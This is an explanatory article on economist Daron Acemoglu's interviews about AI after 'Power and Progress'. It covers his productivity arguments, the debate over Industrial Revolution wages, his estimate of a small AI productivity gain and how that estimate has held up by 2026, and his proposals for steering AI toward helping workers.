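# Daron Acemoglu's interviews on AI after "Power and Progress", 2023 to 2025

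## What argument about technology did Acemoglu bring to these interviews?

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies why some societies grow rich and who within them benefits. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. In May 2023 he and Johnson published *Power and Progress*, a history of technology from medieval windmills to ChatGPT. They argue that better technology does not automatically make most people better off. Whether it does depends on what kind of technology people choose to build and whether workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. ChatGPT had been released about six months earlier, and interviewers wanted to hear what the argument meant for artificial intelligence.

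Acemoglu's 2023 interviews promoted the book. Just before publication, the journalist Bethany McLean and the economist Luigi Zingales questioned him on the podcast Capitalisn't, in *Is Technological Progress Good For Everyone?* On 23 May, Justin Kempf drew out the fullest account of the economics on Democracy Paradox, in *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity*. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson help to direct, lists his appearances on Stephanie Flanders's *Stephanomics* on 1 June, where he stressed unions and regulation, and on the BBC's *HARDtalk* on 12 June, where he and Stephen Sackur discussed who loses from technological progress. In November he recorded a long conversation with Robert Wright for the NonZero podcast, *The Trouble with Techno-Optimism*, which Wright opened with what optimists get wrong about economic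 history.

In 2024 the interviews turned to AI hype and Acemoglu's estimate that AI would take over only about 5% of work within ten years. Steven Levitt, co-author of *Freakonomics*, interviewed him on People I (Mostly) Admire in February. The physicist Sean Carroll followed in July with Mindscape's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology, Inequality, and Power*, and the philosopher David Edmonds in September with Social Science Bites' *Daron Acemoglu on Artificial Intelligence*. Policy Prompt released its episode in October, just before the Nobel announcement. The questions broadened after the prize, and Tom Clark asked about democracy and liberty as well as technology in Prospect's *Daron Acemoglu the top thinker of 2024*.

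### One man and a dog

In the Richmond Fed's *Daron Acemoglu* (2023), a print interview, Acemoglu said that in his early work on growth he shared the usual expectation that a growing economy benefits everyone, including workers. Fifteen years of research had left him less certain.

Acemoglu came to doubt a belief he calls the "productivity bandwagon." As he explained it to Kempf, the belief is that new machinery makes companies more productive, so they want to expand and hire. Their competitors want the same workers, and the bidding pushes up wages without anyone having to plan or fight for it.

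To show how productivity can rise without raising wages, Acemoglu tells an old joke of uncertain origin. The factory of the future has two employees, a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the machines. As an invented example, suppose this factory makes 1,000 gadgets a day, and the owner then installs machines that are twice as good. Output per worker doubles to 2,000, which most newspaper articles would treat as good news for the worker. But if the owner hires a second man, the factory still makes 2,000. When Kempf raised this case, Acemoglu replied that the new man would look after the dog too. The owner has no reason to hire another worker, and rivals have no reason to poach the one he has, so nothing pushes the wage up.

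Marginal productivity is what one more worker adds to output, and in this factory it was zero before the new machines and is still zero after them. The result is different at a firm of ten electricians who each fix two faults a day at $150 a fault, if a new diagnostic tool lets each of them fix three. An eleventh electrician is now worth $450 a day to the firm instead of $300, and as long as customers want the extra repairs, the same is true at every other firm with the tool. In this case higher productivity raises wages, as the bandwagon argument predicts. Acemoglu also used electricians as an example when he told Carroll that AI could help by giving an ordinary electrician better information during a hard job, which would bring their work closer to that of the best.

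Economists often miss the gap between average and marginal productivity because the two move in proportion in their standard teaching model. In that model, the Cobb-Douglas formula, output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is machinery, L is labour and A is the state of technology. One more worker adds (1−α)·Y/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker, so anything that doubles the average also doubles the marginal figure. In the dog's factory the formula is closer to Y = A·K, which doesn't include labour, so A can double without changing what another worker adds. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, make the same point about Cobb-Douglas. They grant that the two measures also move together when returns to scale are constant and the price of capital doesn't rise with demand. That is quite a large concession, since many growth models make roughly these assumptions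 about the long run.

Marginal productivity is only part of Acemoglu's account of wages, because productive workers can still be badly paid. His example is Britain's Master and Servant Acts, which let employers have workers jailed for leaving to take a better job. "Power and Progress" therefore emphasizes countervailing powers, such as unions, regulators, civil society and voters strong enough to check large companies.

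Automation, meaning machines or software doing tasks that workers did before, moves a workplace towards the one in the joke, while new tasks move it away. New tasks are kinds of work that did not exist until a technology made them possible. Railways, for example, needed conductors, mechanics and engineers. Henry Ford automated a great deal, but his factories also took on engineers, repair crews and clerks. Acemoglu told Edmonds he prefers the term "new tasks" to "augmenting", because he does not mean helping someone tighten screws faster.

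Acemoglu calls automation that barely saves money "so-so technology" (the Democracy Paradox transcript sometimes prints this as "social technology"). His example is automated customer service. Companies cut their costs a little, callers waste time without getting their problems solved, and the people who used to answer the phones lose their jobs. A machine that made a product dramatically cheaper could raise demand enough to create jobs elsewhere, but so-so technology displaces workers while producing hardly any of that compensating growth.

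Acemoglu wants engineers to aim for machine usefulness. He contrasts this with the goal he attributes to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who shaped early thinking about computers. He says Turing led the field to judge machines by how closely they match human intelligence. He told Kempf that a calculator is useful without being intelligent, and he told Levitt that the computer mouse, hypertext and menu-driven software came from the usefulness tradition. He thinks engineers will tend to build replacements for people if they aim to imitate them, and tools if they aim to extend what people can do. He would use taxes, subsidies and stronger worker bargaining to favour the tools.

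### "This time is the same"

Nearly every host opened by asking, in some form, whether technology hadn't always worked out in the end. McLean offered to "play Pollyanna" and asked why a time lag should matter if living standards rose for everybody. Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, made the objection less charitably in a review on the Cato Institute's *Power and Progress* page, arguing that poor workers who missed the early gains, or their descendants, benefited enormously in the long run.

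Acemoglu accepts that technology has raised living standards in the long run, but disputes that it does so automatically. He told Carroll that people kept assuming he must believe this time is different, and that he kept answering, "this time is the same". For roughly the first 90 years of British industrialisation, from about 1750, the average worker's real income hardly grew while factory owners made fortunes. The wages of weavers, the skilled elite of the textile trade, fell to about 30% of their earlier level. Life expectancy at birth in Manchester dropped to around 30 years. Conditions improved from about 1850, he argues, because people fought for it. The Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, collected three million signatures in the 1840s, and the authorities jailed their leaders. Unions organised illegally before they won recognition. Employers also began using technology that made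 workers more productive, alongside technology that replaced them.

Acemoglu conceded to McLean that if someone really believes progress was bound to come, "it's very difficult to disprove that point." There is only one British Industrial Revolution to look at. But he can show that powerful people resisted the changes at every step, which makes inevitability less plausible without ruling it out.

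His other main example is the period from 1945 to about 1980. Automation was fast then too, as numerically controlled machine tools spread through industry. Yet wages kept up with productivity, and the pay of less educated workers grew faster than that of graduates. He credits the new tasks that arrived alongside automation and unions that could bargain for a share of the gains. After about 1980, he says, American companies kept automating offices and factories, but fewer new tasks appeared, and the real earnings of many workers without degrees fell.

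He often quotes numbers, and some of them are inaccurate. He told Levitt that real wages after the war grew about 2.5% a year, so that a worker starting at 20 would have "almost doubled" their income by 40. At 2.5% a year, wages rise 64% in 20 years. Doubling would take 28 years at that rate, or 20 years at 3.5%. A worker might well have doubled their pay by 40 because pay also rises with experience, but Acemoglu based his claim on the 2.5% growth alone.

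The figure for weavers is about right. Acemoglu and Johnson report that weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Adjusted for prices, they estimate that it fell by roughly three quarters from its peak around 1800.

The claim about 90 years of stagnant wages is less well supported. Loungani (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, quotes the book as saying that machines "did not raise worker incomes for almost a hundred years". On Capitalisn't, Acemoglu said that real wages "probably fell" for eight or nine decades. In a later paper, however, Acemoglu and Johnson describe economy-wide real wages as largely flat from the late 1700s to 1820 and rising from sometime in the 1830s. The series they cite show a gain of between 8% and 40% from 1770 to 1833. Much of that range comes from disputes over the price of food and other necessities.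 They favor the price index that implies a smaller gain. One reason they give is that the original version of the other index set the weight of bread in a worker's budget partly from a 1734 political pamphlet. The claim that real wages "hardly grew" is therefore defensible, but the claim that they fell holds only for particular trades.

### The Luddites and cheap clothing

Edmonds pressed Acemoglu hardest on what the history implies. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, objected to mechanised looms. Edmonds argued that the looms spread anyway and now everyone has cheap clothes, and he asked whether Acemoglu would rather people made them by hand.

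Acemoglu complicated his own story by adding that the weavers had been doing so well because machines had taken over spinning. Cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which was still done by hand, and many former spinners moved into it. Automation had raised wages by creating demand for workers in the next stage of production. When the power loom automated weaving, the weavers had no similarly large source of work to move into.

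Edmonds said he found it hard to picture a kinder way to introduce the loom, except more slowly. Acemoglu said slowness was the wrong way to look at it. He would have wanted other technologies to arrive at the same time and create new jobs for the weavers at decent pay. "Automation is not our enemy," he said. "Excessive automation is our enemy." Edmonds objected that displaced workers may lack the training for the new jobs. Acemoglu partly conceded the point, saying there might be transition problems, "but at least their children would have opportunities."

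He then cited American farming, which went from half the labour force in the later 19th century to about 2%, while manufacturing and an expanding high-school system took in many of the people who left or their children. Acemoglu called this outcome fortunate rather than planned, and when Edmonds pointed out that the market had solved the problem in this case, he replied, "Right." He would not rely on the same luck again. That is reasonable, but nobody deliberately steered the technology in the success story he cites.

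### Was it the machines?

A more damaging objection is that population growth caused British wages to stagnate. Crafts and Mills (2020) make this case in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, using a statistical model of births, deaths and wages in England from 1570 to 1850. Before 1760, they estimate, the population could grow by only 0.4% a year without pulling wages down. Industrialisation raised that limit to 1.5%, but at the same time earlier marriage and fewer deaths from epidemics made the population surge. Real wages grew 0.15% a year between 1780 and 1840, or about 9% over the 60 years. In a simulation without the surge, they grow 1.15% a year and nearly double. On this view, the new technology kept wages from collapsing. Crafts and Mills present the simulation as a reference scenario because it leaves out any effect of population on invention. They kept the main finding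 when the *Economic Journal* published the work in 2022.

Crafts (2020) adds in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that productivity did not grow enough for workers to have missed out on large gains. Output per worker rose about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real earnings rose about 12%. A wider gap opened after 1820 but had mostly closed by 1850. Labour's share of national income rose from roughly 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, when it should have fallen if machines were enriching owners at workers' expense. Crafts cites Acemoglu's earlier work with the economist Pascual Restrepo as one of the studies that treat the period as a warning about AI, and says economists who want such a precedent should look elsewhere.

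Acemoglu did not discuss this with Kempf, Carroll, Levitt or Edmonds. In the main text of their 2024 paper, he and Johnson mention population growth in a footnote, as one of several shocks to living standards, and do not try to compare its effect with that of machinery. Their best reply is that population growth weighed on everyone, yet weavers' pay fell by more than half while the weekly wage in cotton factories stayed near 120 pence.

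Even there, the dates don't fit well. By Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, when most of the fall had already happened. The number of handloom weavers rose over the same years, from 212,000 to 240,000. Too many people entering an easily learned trade seems to explain the fall at least as well as machines displacing them. The power loom probably did not start the decline, though it did eventually almost eliminate the trade, with 3,000 handloom weavers left by 1862.

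## How large did he say AI's economic effect would be, and how has that held up?

In an April 2024 paper, "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years. Goldman Sachs was forecasting 9%. Both figures refer to total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain.

In the journal version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses a form of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If AI makes certain tasks cheaper, the productivity gain for the whole economy is those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. For example, if AI made a tenth of the economy 20% cheaper to run, productivity would rise by 2%.

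In an interview in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), Acemoglu went through the inputs to his estimate, all of which came from other people's research. Eloundou and colleagues had judged that AI could transform about 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value. Thompson and colleagues had estimated that about 23% of those tasks would be worth automating within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments, one on professional writing and one in customer service, pointed to an average saving of 27% in labour costs.

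Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%, but Acemoglu's answer was 0.66%. The missing step is that wages are only part of what a task costs. In the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from a centre that Acemoglu helps to direct, labour's share is 53.5%. A 27% saving on labour is therefore a saving of about 14% on the whole task:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

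He then lowered this to 0.53%, because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks and he expected AI to help less with hard ones. He expected GDP to rise more than productivity, by about 0.9%, because companies would also invest in the new technology. Other sources give slightly different figures. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the April draft, puts the ceiling for TFP at 0.71%, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the GDP effect at 1.1% to 1.6%.

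The 23% is the weakest input. Thompson and colleagues studied computer vision (software that interprets images), and Acemoglu applied their figure to AI in general. A factory that wants a camera to spot cracked tiles may have to pay for a system trained on its own tiles, but it can subscribe to a language model right away.

He also left out the experiment with the largest saving, 56%, in which Peng and colleagues tested an AI assistant on programmers. He thought the exercise was too simple to represent other work. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs calculated that including all the studies would increase the average saving to 36%, which would raise Acemoglu's final estimate to only about 0.9%.

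Disagreements about several inputs at once change the result much more, because the formula multiplies them. If both the share of tasks and the saving double, the gain is four times as large. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own values into the same formula in 2024 and got ten times Acemoglu's answer.

| | Acemoglu | Acemoglu, with task share and saving doubled | Aghion and Bunel |
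|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 46% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 54% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 2.7% | 6.8% |

Even if every exposed task became worth automating and his other inputs stayed the same, the gain would be only 2.9%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. To predict a much larger gain, a forecaster has to argue that AI can affect far more of the economy, saves far more on each task, or does something the calculation leaves out, such as creating new products or speeding up science.

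### Tasks are not jobs

Acemoglu's 5% estimate refers to tasks, including tasks that people still do with AI's help. Bloomberg instead reported in an October 2024 headline that AI could do only 5% of jobs, but a job is a bundle of tasks. If AI took over two hours of paperwork in everyone's forty-hour week, it would be doing 5% of all tasks and would change every job without eliminating any. The same 5% could also be concentrated in a few occupations and eliminate them. Acemoglu's estimate is consistent with either case.

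In the text of *MIT economist says AI can do only 5% of jobs*, a reprint of the Bloomberg interview, Wittenstein (2024) was a little more careful, writing that AI might take over "or at least heavily" aid that share of jobs. Acemoglu probably encouraged the confusion by talking about "that 5%" without saying 5% of what. In Bloomberg Intelligence's *AI Economic Impact Overstated, Says MIT's Acemoglu* (2024), an interviewer asked him what percentage of jobs AI would affect. He gave no figure, saying it depended on the time horizon and on which kind of AI people chose to build.

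Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025) repeated the mistake by citing 5% of jobs in its headline, and also presented an estimate for the United States as one for global GDP.

### "I'm not an AI pessimist"

Allison Nathan began the Goldman Sachs interview, published on 25 June 2024, by comparing Acemoglu's estimates with her firm's. Her colleague Briggs expected AI to automate a quarter of all work tasks and to raise productivity by 9% and GDP by 6.1%.

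The two sets of numbers don't cover quite the same period. Briggs's 9% is for an economy that has fully adopted AI, and he agreed that many tasks might not be worth automating within ten years. His 6.1% for GDP is the part he expected by 2034. It is therefore the fairer figure to compare with Acemoglu's 0.9%, and it is still nearly seven times as large. Briggs traced over 80% of the productivity gap to assumptions about how many tasks AI would automate and whether displaced workers would move into new kinds of work that raised output further, a gain Acemoglu had not counted.

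Acemoglu told Nathan that they disagreed mostly about timing. He accepted that AI could change scientific research and lead to new products, but thought few if any such changes would arrive within ten years. Nathan asked whether AI would get better and cheaper, as technologies usually do. "Absolutely," Acemoglu said, but he doubted that more data and more chips would do it quickly. He said training a model on twice as much Reddit text might make it better at chatting but wouldn't necessarily help a customer service agent fix somebody's video connection.

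She then cited research by Acemoglu's MIT colleague David Autor, who found that 60% of workers are in occupations that did not exist 80 years ago. Acemoglu said he hoped people would use AI to create new tasks, but added that such effects were "not a law of nature".

That is a good reason not to assume a large benefit from new tasks, but it hardly justifies assuming none. By his own account, new tasks kept appearing in the United States after 1980, only more slowly. His 0.53% is better read as an estimate of AI's effect on existing work than as a forecast of its total effect.

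In July he told CNBC's Brian Sullivan that AI could help with some things but was "not going to suddenly revolutionize everything we do", according to MIT News's summary of the clip. On the Bloomberg Intelligence podcast in September, he said he had written the paper because journalists, consultants and colleagues were pressing managers to do something about AI, and companies were spending money on it without knowing what they would use it for.

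John Lee asked him there what would make him more bullish. Acemoglu said he would be shocked if AI wrote articles or made news programmes as well as his hosts did, or taught children well while forming the same bond with them as a teacher does. Asked about investing, he treated the technology and the shares as separate questions. He cited John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest, in which people bet on what others will find attractive. He said shares in the chipmaker Nvidia could do well for a year even if he was right about everything.

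"I'm not an AI pessimist," he told Bloomberg's Jeran Wittenstein in the interview published on 2 October. He then described three ways the boom might go:

- **A soft landing.** The hype cools slowly and companies invest in modest uses.
- **A crash.** The frenzy builds for "another year or so", technology shares collapse, and investors and students lose interest in AI.
- **A long mania.** Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars and cut large numbers of jobs over several years, then scramble to rehire people when the technology disappoints. The whole economy suffers.

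He thought some combination of the crash and the long mania was most likely, because executives were too afraid of missing out to slow down.

In another Bloomberg interview with Wittenstein, Acemoglu said, "I hope I'm wrong," and that some productivity growth would be "really cool." "But I don't see it yet," he added, according to MIT News.

By May 2025 he was using the forecast to advise managers, in a video for MIT Sloan Management Review that the Stone Center lists as *Nobel Laureate Busts the AI Hype* (2025). Business Today's quotations seem to come from this video. Acemoglu called his figures "just guesses" about a fast-changing technology, but stood by the reasoning. He said he didn't expect any existing occupation to disappear within five or ten years. He said managers should stop looking for costs to cut and instead ask where their employees could help create new products and services.

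### What can be judged by the end of 2026

Acemoglu's forecast has barely changed. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an interview published by Fortune in June, gave his estimates as about 5% of tasks and 0.55% for total factor productivity. Acemoglu said that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and he doubted that this was near.

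Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026) is a Chinese translation of an essay Acemoglu published in July 2026. According to its summary, he expects AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work completely over the next ten years. That forecast runs to 2036, while his original one ends in 2034. Complete replacement is also a narrower measure than the one in the 2024 paper, which also counted tasks where AI only helps. It would be fairest to judge him by the 2034 date and the broader definition.

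The inputs can be judged sooner, since they describe AI as it was in about 2023, and they look too low. Acemoglu said in August 2026 that you would need "your head in the sand" to think current models merely string plausible words together. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, also reported his praise for AI's advances in coding and mathematics. But Acemoglu still saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, the subject of the experiment he had set aside as unrepresentative, and said that customer service employment had barely changed.

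It is harder to say how much too low his estimate is. In a 2026 paper hosted on Anthropic's website, Anton Korinek and colleagues modelled three scenarios up to 2030. By the Stone Center's comparison, they got TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. Their lowest scenario has inputs close to Acemoglu's and reaches his ten-year total in six years. So economists still treat an estimate like his as possible, but at the bottom of the range.

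Official productivity figures can't settle this yet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is about the average since 1947. Newsroom America reported much faster growth for that quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%, in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but it had reported only 1.4% for the quarter before.

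Acemoglu's forecast amounts to about 0.07 percentage points a year. That is too small to detect in such noisy data, and even Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would be hard to pick out. The data also measure output per hour, which rises when companies buy more equipment as well as when TFP grows. Still, the data are evidence against a huge boost having already arrived. The highest Korinek scenario averages 2.1 points a year, and if AI were already adding that much, productivity would hardly be growing without it.

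Companies are buying AI. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. For scale, 0.66% of a $30 trillion economy is about $200 billion a year. But the productivity gain is what customers get beyond what they pay, and revenue doesn't measure that. A company that spends $1 million on AI to save $1 million in wages has gained nothing, an extreme case of what Acemoglu calls "so-so technology".

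Sales like these suggest that adoption has been faster than sceptics expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This is stronger evidence against Acemoglu's inputs, particularly the 23%, than against his TFP figure.

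The job figures are more worrying and harder to interpret. According to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), white-collar employment in the United States had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers named AI as a possible cause, but it can't easily explain the start of the decline, which came only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had done much with it. If AI turns out to have caused much of the fall, Acemoglu will have been right to worry about displacement. He would expect so-so technology to bring job losses alongside only average productivity growth.

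### The crash that came late

Acemoglu got the timing of his crash scenario wrong. In October 2024 he put it "another year or so" away, which meant around late 2025, but AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Chip shares fell further, losing a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

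Even after another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, about a third higher than on the day Bloomberg published his warning. An "AI winter" hasn't followed either, as revenue is still growing fast. His scenario of a long mania fits better so far, since companies did keep spending for years. In that scenario, companies come to regret the job cuts and try to rehire people, which would vindicate him, but this hasn't happened on any large scale.

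Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, was the other prominent sceptic in the June 2024 report and had asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. In *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a Goldman Sachs podcast with Nathan and his colleague George Lee, he began with what he had got wrong. Far more consumers had taken up AI than he expected, and the technology had made "incredible progress". He had also predicted that the big cloud companies would cut spending if their shares lagged behind the market, but when the shares did lag, the companies spent more.

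Covello was nevertheless "as or more skeptical" about the economics. Chipmakers were making enormous profits while many of their customers, and their customers' customers, lost money on AI. He said he now preferred the cloud companies' shares to the chipmakers', four months before chip shares began to fall. For him, everything depended on whether the businesses using AI make or save money from it. That is close to what Acemoglu's formula is meant to measure, and the answer would come well before 2034. Covello suggested there might be a problem if people were still saying it was early in another two years. Nathan reminded him that in 2024 he had also given it 18 months to two years.

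## How would he redirect AI, and what did interviewers doubt about it?

In May 2023, Justin Kempf asked Acemoglu on the podcast Democracy Paradox which policies would bring back shared prosperity. Acemoglu said it was a good place to end "because it's our weakest point", and that nobody had a simple solution. He said specific policies would work only after people decided what they wanted from machines, then changed how they talked about technology and built better institutions. He still listed some policies, and he has repeated most of them since.

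### What he would change

His most developed proposal is to tax labour and machinery equally. In an invented example, a job costs an employer $100 a day, of which $30 goes in tax and $70 reaches the worker. An untaxed machine can do the job for $90. The employer saves $10 by buying it, but a $90 machine has replaced work that somebody would have done for $70. Equal taxes would remove the reason to buy that machine, while companies could still buy machines that are cheaper than workers before tax.

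Acemoglu told David Edmonds on Social Science Bites that American companies pay 30% tax when they hire people and "zero tax" when they buy machinery. His own research shows a smaller gap. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), he, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated the effective tax on labour at between a quarter and a third, and the tax on equipment and software at about 10% for much of the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. His 30% figure is therefore fair, and his zero is a slight exaggeration. The zero has become more accurate since a 2025 law let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which brings the tax on an investment that only just breaks even close to zero.

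AI complicates the remedy because a company that subscribes to a chatbot isn't buying equipment, and it deducts the fee as it would wages. Higher taxes on machinery would fall on whoever owns the chips and affect the subscriber only through the subscription price. Cutting taxes on employment would help more directly.

He would also subsidise technology that helps workers. In Policy Prompt's *History Claps Back on Techno-Optimism, with Daron Acemoglu*, recorded in the summer of 2024, he described an assistant that would let nurses do some of the work now left to doctors. His favourite example was education. Schools could use AI to produce lessons, grade tests and answer students' questions, or teachers could use it to find out what particular groups of students were struggling with and reorganise the class accordingly. He knew of no education company preparing for the second approach, and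 he thought most schools wouldn't want it because they were trying to cut costs. This is a reasonable argument for a subsidy, since companies rarely build products without expecting buyers.

The digital advertising tax would take 20% to 30% of what companies earn from online ads. Acemoglu gave the Policy Prompt hosts two arguments for it. Platforms make money by provoking people into staying online, which he blames for some of the damage to mental health and politics, so governments should tax the ads as they tax cigarettes. He cared more about the second argument, that free, ad-funded services leave no room for other business models. A small social network that charged a subscription would lose its users to Facebook. He would spend the revenue on things like public AI research and resources for teachers.

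As an example of what might develop in that space, he told Sean Carroll on Mindscape that people in Taiwan use AI to build democratic platforms and hold officials to account. He doubted that any of those tools could survive in the American market. But the tax might not help them, because Facebook could still be free to its users. A tax on revenue can also hurt small competitors more than large ones. If two ad-funded sites each pay a 25% tax, a large site that spends $60 on running costs for every $100 of advertising revenue keeps $15, while a small one that spends $80 loses $5. Exempting small companies would fix this, but he didn't mention an exemption on the podcast.

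He told Kempf that governments should stop big technology companies from simply taking people's data. He supported data unions, an idea he credited to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. One person has no bargaining power because a company can easily do without their data, but a union could withhold the data of millions. He also wanted governments to consider breaking up the largest companies, although he didn't think this would be a full solution.

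Workers would need a say as well. Acemoglu told Carroll that developers working alone were unlikely to build good tools for workers, because much of what goes wrong in a job is known only to the people doing it. Outside pressure had changed companies before. Unions won better pay from carmakers, and regulators made them fit seat belts. But he told Kempf he didn't think "the old model of unions" would work any more, and he didn't say what should replace it.

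He used Sweden to show that workers can gain power without ruining business. He told Carroll that the country was very unequal until the Social Democrats took office in 1932. The party had dropped Marxism some 20 years earlier, and the unions saw that companies would stop investing if workers took everything. The resulting bargain between government, employers and unions raised wages fast while exporters thrived. This is good evidence for bargaining but weaker evidence for redirecting technology, because after the war Swedish unions largely accepted labour-saving machinery and pushed for retraining and generous benefits for people who lost their jobs.

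### From a list of hopes to four policies

By September 2024 Acemoglu was more careful to say what he didn't want. He told Edmonds, "I do not ever advocate state control," by which he meant officials choosing the technology that companies should adopt. He wanted "the soft hand of the state in tipping the scales". A profile in Prospect also described him as mindful that invention is "evolutionary, organic" and wary of heavy industrial policy.

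Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) set out the programme in more detail. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* considered nine policy directions, including intellectual property protection for workers' expertise and investment in health care and education. They argued that companies may underinvest in pro-worker AI tools because their incentives are wrong, past choices are hard to reverse, and belief in automation is so widespread.

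In July, Acemoglu cut the list to four policies in an essay, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right". The summary in Huxiu's Chinese translation lists them. He wrote that worker-friendly AI was within reach of existing models and easy to develop. The same month, Acemoglu (2026) made the general case in The Atlantic, in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*.

| | To Kempf, May 2023 | To Carroll, Edmonds and Policy Prompt, 2024 | Essay, July 2026 |
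|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labour and machinery | End the bias against labour | The same | Equal rates |
| Subsidies | Worker-friendly technology | Technology that creates new tasks | Demonstration projects |
| Digital advertising | A tax | A tax of 20–30% | A tax, to weaken monopolies |
| Data | Regulation and data unions | No specific plan | A market for high-quality data |
| Large companies | Consider breaking them up | Antitrust action | No separate policy |
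| Workers' voice | Needed, but not through old-style unions | Collective bargaining | Not among the four |

Acemoglu's proposals changed most on data policy. In 2023 he worried mainly about companies taking data. He told Kempf that the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was "a great idea, but it backfired", because technology companies found ways around it and it may have made things worse. He gave no evidence for this, but sensibly concluded that governments would have to experiment. By 2026 he wanted experts to be able to create valuable data and sell it.

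Electricians would at least get paid, but they might also be training their replacements. An electrician who sells a thousand worked examples of difficult repairs may be paid once, while the buyer can use them for years. Whether the market helps electricians depends on what the buyer builds, which is the problem the programme was supposed to solve.

### Can governments steer invention?

Carroll asked whether Acemoglu wanted to shape which technologies people invent, or let science advance and shape only how people use them. Acemoglu said he didn't want a bureau telling scientists what to work on, and that science needs competing ideas and decentralised decisions. But he said scientists' choices already depend on careers, money and business models, so the direction they take may not be the right one.

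His example of redirecting technology was renewable energy. An energy researcher in the 1990s would probably have worked on better engines or cheaper coal, because those were "the only game in town". Then California introduced regulations, Germany passed a law that required more investment in solar panels, and several countries subsidised clean research or taxed carbon. Patents for renewable technology rose sharply. Chinese manufacturers saw the opportunity in Germany, built bigger factories and learned to cut thinner wafers for their panels. The cost of solar power fell more than tenfold in about 15 years, he said, although no government had designed the panels.

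This answers Carroll well. Governments did change what people invented, and they did it mostly by changing what was profitable. (The Manhattan Project, which Acemoglu also cited, is a poor example of a light touch.)

But clean energy was much easier to steer than AI, because no meter shows whether a piece of software helps workers. Solar panels are easy to tell from coal plants, and a meter shows how much electricity each produces, so Germany could reward solar power without knowing which company would make the best panel.

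### What about China?

Acemoglu agreed with Edmonds that the market eventually found work for displaced American farm workers, but he still wouldn't "blindly leave it to the market". He said there were many kinds of market, including one in which companies serve only their shareholders and one in which they share gains with workers. He worried about today's AI market because a few companies more powerful than Standard Oil controlled it.

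Edmonds then asked how American companies could keep their workers if Chinese competitors replaced all of theirs with cheaper machines. Acemoglu replied that the United States has a lot of freedom to choose because it leads in many technologies and other countries tend to follow. He added that China regulates AI very heavily and its AI industry is booming anyway. He dislikes the Chinese government's aims and methods, but he called the idea that the slightest regulation would let China surge ahead "complete bogus". He also said China should use robots because its workforce is shrinking so fast, while the United States has plenty of people who want good jobs.

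None of this quite answers the question, which was about costs. China's experience does suggest that strict rules and rapid investment can coexist, but one of his examples, rules about who may play video games, doesn't make a car factory more expensive to run. Although the shortage of workers explains why China automates, it doesn't help an American company whose customers can buy the cheaper Chinese product.

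A better reply would have been that cutting taxes on labour to even up the US tax system would make American workers cheaper to employ, which would help their employers compete. And if he is right that good tools make workers much more productive, companies that use them needn't have higher costs. The risk is greater if the government raises taxes on machinery or subsidises the wrong tools. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, warned more generally in Fortune in February 2026 that America could lose its lead in AI through bad decisions.

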